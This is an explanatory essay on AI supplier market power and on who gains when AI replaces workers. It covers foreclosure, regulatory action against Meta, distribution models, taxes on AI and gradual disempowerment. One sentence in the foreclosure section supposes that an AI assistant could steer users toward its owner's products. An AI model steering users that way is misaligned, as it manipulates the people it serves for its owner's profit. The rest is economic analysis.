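Many companies that sell AI products don't have their own model. Cursor, a popular tool for writing software, was built largely on Anthropic's models. In February 2025, Anthropic launched a competing tool, Claude Code. By early 2026, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools, according to figures cited by Brookings.

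Customers gained a new product, and nothing in the Brookings account suggests that Anthropic cut off Cursor. But Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing products with its models without its permission. In 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, another coding company, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI and Google also prohibit customers from using their services to develop competing models.

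A firm that controls something its rivals need can use that control to keep them out of a market, which economists call foreclosure. A supplier can do this without cutting rivals off completely. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a supplier that gives rivals slower or less reliable service than its own product gets. An AI assistant could also direct users to its owner's products.

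Foreclosing a rival pays only if enough of the customers it loses switch to the supplier's own product. Suppose a coding tool has 1,000 customers, and the company that supplies its model earns $10 a month from each. The supplier also has its own coding tool, which earns it $25 a month per customer. If the supplier slows down the rival and 200 customers leave, it loses 200 × $10 = $2,000 a month. If 120 of them switch to its own tool, it gains 120 × $25 = $3,000 and comes out $1,000 ahead. If only 60 switch, it gains $1,500 and ends up $500 worse off.

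The rival might also move its other 800 customers to a different AI model, which would cost the supplier another $8,000. Competition between suppliers therefore protects companies like Cursor, as long as they can switch. Besanson's model has only one supplier, so it probably overstates the danger where several AI models are equally good. It fits better where a company has designed its product around features that only one AI model has.

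Barnett explains an older objection to worries about foreclosure. If customers will pay $50 for a coding tool and it costs $10 to make apart from the model, a monopoly supplier can charge $40 for the model and take all the profit, so it gains nothing by driving out the toolmaker. Barnett accepts some exceptions, such as Microsoft's campaign against the Netscape browser, which threatened the position of Windows. A tool like Cursor could pose a similar threat to model suppliers because it makes it easier for users to switch between models. This would change if a model developer bought the tool. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler reported in May 2026 that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, would probably buy Cursor.

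Suppliers can also reserve their strongest models for certain customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing cybersecurity. The OECD sees this as an example of how early partners can gain an undue advantage. Besanson argues that this advantage may last longer than the advantage of faster service, because competition between ordinary models doesn't erode it. But if the model is dangerous, selling it to everyone could do more harm than the loss of competition. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a supplier chose its partners for safety or for business reasons.

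### What competition authorities can do

Ramzanali and Wheeler want a law to stop model suppliers from discriminating unfairly between customers in price, speed or quality. Suppliers could still sell their own applications, but could not cut off customers for competing with them or use customers' data to copy their products. Brookings also supports a ban on unreasonable discrimination, and doubts that existing US law would prevent such discrimination, because even a monopolist can often refuse to deal with a competitor.

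Equal prices alone would not protect independent toolmakers. Suppose a model costs $20 per user to run, and the supplier charges everyone $40, including its own coding division. Each toolmaker has another $10 in costs per user, so an independent one can't sell below $50 without losing money. The supplier can sell its own tool for $45 and still make $15, because the $40 its division pays is a transfer within the company. A regulator would therefore have to look at the gap between the price of the model and the price of the finished product. It would also need to test service quality, since a customer can't easily tell whether slow service is deliberate or caused by a busy data centre.

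The French authority puts more emphasis on making switching easier. Interoperability means products from different companies work together, so a start-up's agent could use an office program as easily as the program owner's own agent can. Portability means customers can take their data and history with them. Suppose moving to another agent costs a company $60,000 and it plans two years ahead. Its present supplier can charge up to $30,000 a year more than an equally good rival before the company has a reason to leave. If portability halves the cost of moving, that margin falls to $15,000 a year.

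The Autorité recommends enforcing existing rules before writing new ones, partly because legislation develops more slowly than AI. It also wants open standards for agents that buy things, so that one large company can't set the rules for everybody. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission has decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large platforms, to generative AI services.

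The Commission has acted faster against Meta. In October 2025, Meta introduced a policy barring rival general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp, and the Commission opened an investigation in December. Meta let the rivals back in for a fee in March 2026, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent to the ban (Gazette.ie, *Meta’s AI rivals must have WhatsApp access*). On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continues (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

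Such interim measures are meant for cases where competition could suffer serious and irreparable harm before a final decision. Meta had five working days to comply, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, that the order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and that Meta risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

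Meta said it would appeal. It objects that OpenAI and other very large companies will get for free a service that ordinary European businesses pay for. This is a reasonable complaint about who should pay, but the ban would also have hurt smaller AI companies, probably more than OpenAI, which has many other ways to reach users. The order came eight months after Meta changed its policy, whereas in the Google search case almost four years passed between the US government's lawsuit and the ruling that Google had broken the law.

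These remedies can keep applications and models open to competitors, but they do little about chips. Akimitsu argues that competition law can't reach the most concentrated layers because they are under foreign or state control. Governments have turned to subsidies instead. The United States has allocated more than $50 billion to its semiconductor industry and the EU €43 billion, according to Korinek and Vipra. New factories could make supply more secure, but those that need the most advanced printing machines will depend on ASML as long as it is the only company that makes them.

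## Who receives the income that wages used to carry

When AI replaces a worker, somebody else receives the money that used to pay her. Who receives it depends largely on the strength of competition among AI suppliers and among the employers who buy from them.

### One lost job and three possible winners

Suppose an insurance company spends $60,000 a year on a claims clerk, including taxes and benefits. An AI agent that does the same work costs its supplier $6,000 a year to run. Replacing the clerk saves $54,000 a year.

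If several suppliers offer equally good agents, they undercut each other until the price is close to $6,000. If insurers compete just as hard, customers receive the full $54,000 through lower premiums.

If the insurer has few rivals, it can buy the agent for $6,000 and leave premiums as they are. Its owners then gain the $54,000.

If only one supplier has an agent good enough for the job, that supplier can charge $59,000, just less than the clerk costs. The supplier gains $53,000 and the insurer saves $1,000.

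The clerk loses her job in all three cases, so the number of layoffs is the same if people buy the same amount of insurance, but the effect on inequality is very different. The poorer half of US households owns 1.1 percent of shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). If these households buy a third of the company's insurance, they gain $18,000 when premiums fall, but about $600 when the saving goes to shareholders. They gain even less when it goes to the AI supplier, if a few founders and early investors own most of that company.

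The supplier's price also depends on the wage dismissed clerks will accept. If other insurers dismiss their clerks too, some clerks may offer to work for $45,000. The supplier then has to charge less than that, or insurers will hire people again.

### When one foreign company sells the AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys AI from a single foreign supplier. Only firms in one of its two sectors can use AI. A firm that adopts it no longer needs unskilled workers, so they all move to the other sector, where each additional worker adds less output than the one before. Their wages fall until everyone has a job, so the model has no unemployment.

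If AI is cheap, prices fall in the sector that uses it, new firms open there, and the country as a whole usually gains. But the displaced workers typically lose, because their wages fall by more than their cost of living.

In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a higher AI price does not help displaced workers. Firms keep using AI as long as it is even slightly cheaper than staff, so the higher price brings back no jobs and only makes products more expensive. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". In standard models, by contrast, a higher AI price leads employers to hire people back. Suppose a clerk who earned $60,000 now earns $40,000 in a restaurant. If cheap AI has lowered her cost of living by 10 percent, her pay buys about as much as $44,400 did before. If expensive AI has lowered it by only 2 percent, her pay buys about as much as $40,800 did.

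The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit of work and an access fee for each firm. The usage fee raises firms' costs, and the access fee reduces the number of firms that can afford to open. Athey and Scott Morton show that the country's real income changes by

(c₀/c₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × Y₁/Y₀.

Here c₀ and c₁ are the cost of one unit of output in the AI-using sector before and after adoption, and α is the share of spending that goes to that sector. F is the cost of opening a firm there without AI, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how easily customers switch between firms. Y₀ and Y₁ are national income before and after adoption, excluding what the supplier takes abroad.

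Suppose α is 0.3 and σ is 4. If AI halves costs, there is no access fee and national income stays the same, the formula gives 1.23, so the country is 23 percent better off. Now suppose the supplier charges so much that costs fall by only 10 percent, the access fee adds a quarter to the cost of opening a firm, and national income falls by 5 percent. The result is

1.032 × 0.978 × 0.95 = 0.96,

which leaves the country 4 percent worse off than it was without AI. Firms still adopt it, because each of them saves a little money and none of them counts the lower wages or the payments that leave the country.

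Capping only one fee does little good. If a regulator limits the usage fee to $6,000 for the clerk's work, the supplier can raise its access fee instead. Athey and Scott Morton therefore favour regulating both fees and helping displaced workers become productive elsewhere, for example by paying for more teaching and nursing.

Double harm is not inevitable, even in this model. A higher AI price shrinks the sector that uses AI, and some of its skilled workers move to the other sector. If unskilled workers there need skilled colleagues to be productive, the new arrivals can raise unskilled workers' wages enough to soften or even reverse the harm.

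### When people at home build the AI

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach a different conclusion about monopoly. They assume that workers in the same country build AI. AI can replace some workers, while others, such as machine learning engineers, can either build it or work alongside it.

As in Restrepo's model, a replaceable worker can't earn more than AI costs for the same work. A builder's wage rises as AI improves, because each hour of building AI replaces more labour. The table applies their model to equal numbers of builders and replaceable workers, who each earned $60,000 before AI. In this example, one builder can now make enough AI to do the work of four replaceable workers. The figures are per pair, one worker from each group.

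| | Before AI | Competing suppliers | One supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable worker's wage | $60,000 | $30,000 | $41,600 |
| Builder's wage | $60,000 | $120,000 | $86,500 |
| Supplier's profit | $0 | $0 | $14,200 |
| Total | $120,000 | $150,000 | $142,300 |

A monopolist sells less AI at a higher price, which keeps replaceable workers' wages up. Before taxes, these workers are therefore better off with a monopoly than with competition. The monopolist also hires fewer builders and produces less in total.

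Taxes can reverse this. With competing suppliers, a 25 percent tax on builders raises enough to bring replaceable workers back to $60,000 and leaves builders with $90,000. With a monopoly, each replaceable worker is $18,400 short, more than the supplier's profit of $14,200. Jackson and Kanik find that in this version of the model, profit covers the shortfall only once a builder can replace about six workers.

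When suppliers compete, the tax rate needed to protect replaceable workers rises at first and then falls as AI improves. If a builder can replace 16 workers, a 19 percent tax is enough, although replaceable workers would earn only $15,000 without the transfer. But if the government wants them to share equally in the gains, the tax rate has to keep rising.

In this model, people who retrain to build AI earn more, but the wage gap doesn't narrow. Their training also makes AI cheaper to build, which lowers the wages of workers whom AI can still replace.

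The two models disagree mainly because Jackson and Kanik assume that employers replace people gradually, while Athey and Scott Morton assume that a firm replaces all its unskilled workers or none. A higher AI price therefore leaves more workers in their old jobs in Jackson and Kanik's model, but a slightly higher price saves no jobs in Athey and Scott Morton's. Gradual replacement seems closer to an office that is replacing staff one task at a time, and all-or-none replacement to a support centre that has already closed.

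Lehr and Restrepo (2025) ask what an AI company should charge if it cares about more than profit. They calculate from US data that a company that wants to maximise welfare should price closer to what AI costs to supply. A company that mainly wants to avoid disruption in the labour market should temporarily charge more than the profit-maximising price, especially when its AI may displace low-paid workers. Low prices spread the benefits of AI but also speed up job losses.

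### The labour share and who owns shares

The labour share in US businesses outside farming was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that, across the whole economy, employee compensation was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income and corporate profits were a record share.

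Chatbots can't explain most of the fall in the labour share. The share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. At least nine points of the thirteen-point fall therefore came before ChatGPT. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reported that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

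Hourly compensation rose by 1.0 percent after inflation over the past year by the Bureau's measure, while output per hour rose by 2.1 percent. Compensation includes benefits and bonuses, so it can rise even when the hourly wages in the monthly jobs report lag behind prices.

Ownership is much more concentrated than wages. The richest 1 percent of US households held $28.3 trillion in shares and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026). The next 9 percent held $20.9 trillion, according to its *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The top 1 percent own about half of all shares, whether the households between the top 10 percent and the bottom half own 5 percent or 15 percent.

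The top 1 percent's shares rose in value by $4.4 trillion in a year, about seven times the total value of the bottom half's shares. These figures leave out shares held through employers' pension plans, which spread ownership somewhat further. Shares made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), so rising share prices now widen wealth gaps more than they used to.

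In Bayraktar's model, households with savings recover part of what automation costs them because they receive some of its profits as higher returns. Households without savings don't get this compensation when wages fall.

### Suppliers' losses and users' gains

Share prices can rise even if AI suppliers are not yet collecting the lost wages. OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and used up about $2.5 billion in cash, according to figures that The Information obtained. If a supplier charges the insurer $5,000 for the clerk's work but spends $6,000 to provide it, the supplier's investors cover the $1,000 difference.

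Nvidia, by contrast, made a profit of $73 billion on revenue of about $130 billion in the financial year to January 2025. Most of that money came from companies building data centres, many of which funded the work with profits from other businesses. Nvidia's income therefore came mostly from investment in future AI sales rather than from wages that employers had already saved.

Users have probably gained more than suppliers so far. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025, with the same kind of survey used to value search engines, that Americans got about $97 billion of value from generative AI in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. Four leading suppliers earned only about $7 billion from it in the United States that year. One percentage point of the labour share is worth more than $200 billion a year, so suppliers' sales in 2024 were far too small to have changed that share much.

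Surveys that ask people what they would accept to give up a free product yield imprecise answers, and the estimate is of little use for judging how the people AI displaced have fared. A clerk who values her chatbot at $100 a month gains $1,200 a year, which does not make up for a $20,000 cut in annual pay. Users would also keep less of the gain if suppliers later raised their prices.

### Countries that lose the jobs and buy the AI

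A country can lose income when foreign companies replace its workers with chatbots. Suppose an American company pays a contractor in Manila $12,000 a year for a support worker, then replaces her with an AI agent from an American supplier for $6,000 a year. The Philippines loses $12,000 a year in export income, while the American company saves $6,000 and the supplier receives the other $6,000. Athey and Scott Morton warn that traded services such as call-centre outsourcing may shrink substantially.

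Income that used to go to wages can also leave the country when employers replace workers with foreign AI. If a British insurer replaces a clerk earning $60,000 with an American AI agent for $59,000, nearly all of that money leaves Britain. If competition lowers the agent's price to $6,000, $54,000 stays in Britain. Countries that buy AI therefore have a stronger interest in competition among suppliers than the countries where those suppliers are based.

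Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, simulates a country that pays a foreign owner a fixed share of its output, about an eighth, for AI every year. The foreign owner gradually buys local businesses, until foreigners own about 70 percent of the country's capital. If the payments grow to a quarter of output or more, that share approaches 100 percent. These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show how yearly payments abroad can lead to a permanent loss of ownership.

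Ordinary profit taxes raise little from these payments. The British insurer deducts the $59,000 as a cost, so it reports only $1,000 of extra profit. Britain's 25 percent tax on that profit raises $250. A 10 percent tax withheld from the payment would raise $5,900. Wossnig finds that such a tax, or one on AI revenue earned in the country, captures money that taxes on profits, robots or computing power largely miss.

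Such a tax may be hard to keep in place. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax hours before large American companies had to make their first payments.

A country that has closed its own support centres also has less bargaining power, as does a company that has dismissed staff it would need again, but open-weight models give the country an alternative.

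### From income to political power

Rich owners of AI could use their money to stop governments from taxing or regulating them, as Athey and Scott Morton mention briefly. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Political spending does not always get an industry what it wants. Much of the AI industry wanted a federal ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. The industry got part of what it wanted in December 2025, when Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

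Broader evidence on the influence of money is also mixed. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States and found that average citizens' views had almost no effect on policy once they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups. Critics pointed out that the middle class and the affluent agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. The affluent in this study were the richest tenth, though, so the findings don't tell us much about the influence of a few companies worth trillions of dollars.

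Workers can also lose bargaining power before they lose their jobs. If 100 support workers strike and AI can handle 80 percent of their work, the employer loses only a fifth of its service. If AI could do the clerk's job for $45,000, her employer can refuse a raise or demand a pay cut without buying the AI. Phillips reports that American workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly in the past five years, but AI became a plausible substitute for most workers only late in that period.

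Governments also depend on wages for tax revenue. Wossnig estimates that taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone in rich countries, or $20,000 of the clerk's $60,000. At the US federal rate of 21 percent, a profit of $54,000 brings in only about $11,300, and a supplier that makes a loss overall pays nothing. Governments recover some of the lost revenue when the clerk finds another job or somebody spends the savings on other people's work.

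### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that these changes could together take away most people's influence over society, even if no AI or company seizes power. Institutions serve people partly because laws and elections require it, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that neglects its population's health and education normally becomes poorer and weaker.

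If AI does most of the work people are now paid to do, governments will depend much less on citizens' labor and the taxes on their wages. People may still vote, but a government that gets its revenue from a few AI companies loses less by ignoring voters. It can also use AI to replace officials who would have refused an order. The companies can spend their profits on shaping laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse these changes. A country or company that refuses to automate falls behind its rivals, so each has a reason to keep automating even if its leaders dislike the likely results.

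Oil states are the closest existing comparison because they can fund themselves without taxing many workers. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a longer period and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, so strong institutions may protect a country if they exist before the money arrives.

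One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that states are far more powerful than companies. In November 2020, China stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, one of the world's largest financial technology companies, two days before it was due. This is good evidence that a determined state can control a rich company, but it is no evidence that citizens can control the state, which is the harder part of the problem.

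Rivalry among AI companies offers some protection, because no single company can easily dictate laws if the others want different ones. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards, putting it on the opposite side from Leading the Future. But AI companies may all oppose higher taxes on AI, and competition also pushes employers to replace people faster.

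Broad share ownership would give people an income that doesn't depend on their work, along with votes in the companies that pay it. But half of American households together own about 1 percent of shares, so most people get little of either.

The argument is strongest for a future in which AI does nearly everything. Today, businesses still pay workers more than half the value of what they produce, and governments depend on taxing those wages. Most people therefore have considerable leverage, which they could use to secure other sources of income before they lose it.

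### Taxes on AI, public stakes and cash

In 2026, several Americans proposed taxes on AI use. According to Wossnig, the investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, while Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search company DuckDuckGo, suggested a 10 percent surcharge on what customers pay for tokens. Amodei suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from the use of AI models.

Token prices have fallen about two-hundredfold a year, according to the critic Dave Friedman, whom Wossnig cites. At that rate, a fixed tax per token that starts at 10 percent of the price would be 20 times the price a year later. Suppliers could also lower their tax by changing how their models divide text into tokens, even if the models did the same work. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids both problems, though customers could still switch to untaxed foreign models.

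How much a tax or public stake brings in depends on who receives the saving. The table shows this for the clerk's job, if all profits are taxable at home:

| Policy | Customers gain | Employer gains | AI supplier gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent surcharge on AI use | $600 | $600 | About $5,400 |
| 21 percent tax on profits | $0 | About $11,300 | About $11,300 |
| 10 percent public stake in AI suppliers | $0 | $0 | $5,300 |
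| 10 percent public stake in all companies | $0 | $5,400 | $5,400 |

In the last column, the supplier has to absorb the surcharge, because the insurer would otherwise keep the clerk. A surcharge on cheap AI raises little revenue and makes the AI more expensive for customers. A government that wants to share the gains therefore needs to know who receives them. A public stake in AI suppliers alone would miss any gains that go to other employers.

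Taxes on wealth apply to gains from any kind of company, provided the owners live in the country. In Wossnig's simulation, such taxes reduce the Gini coefficient of wealth from 0.63 to about 0.15. The coefficient is 0 if everyone owns the same and close to 1 if one household owns everything. No country today has a coefficient near 0.15, so the size of this effect is doubtful. Income taxes that fund a universal basic income leave wealth inequality nearly unchanged in the simulation, although the basic income gives people money to live on.

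Cash payments help displaced workers most directly. In a US trial by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. This suggests that most people would not stop working, but the trial did not test how to pay for such a programme. Giving the same amount to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP. Wossnig finds that if a government promises a basic income without raising enough tax, its debt grows out of control.

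Alaska combines cash payments with public ownership. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays residents a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part time. A similar fund that owned shares in many companies would give people part of the profits from automation, whichever companies earned them. That income would still depend on politics. When Alaska's oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half.
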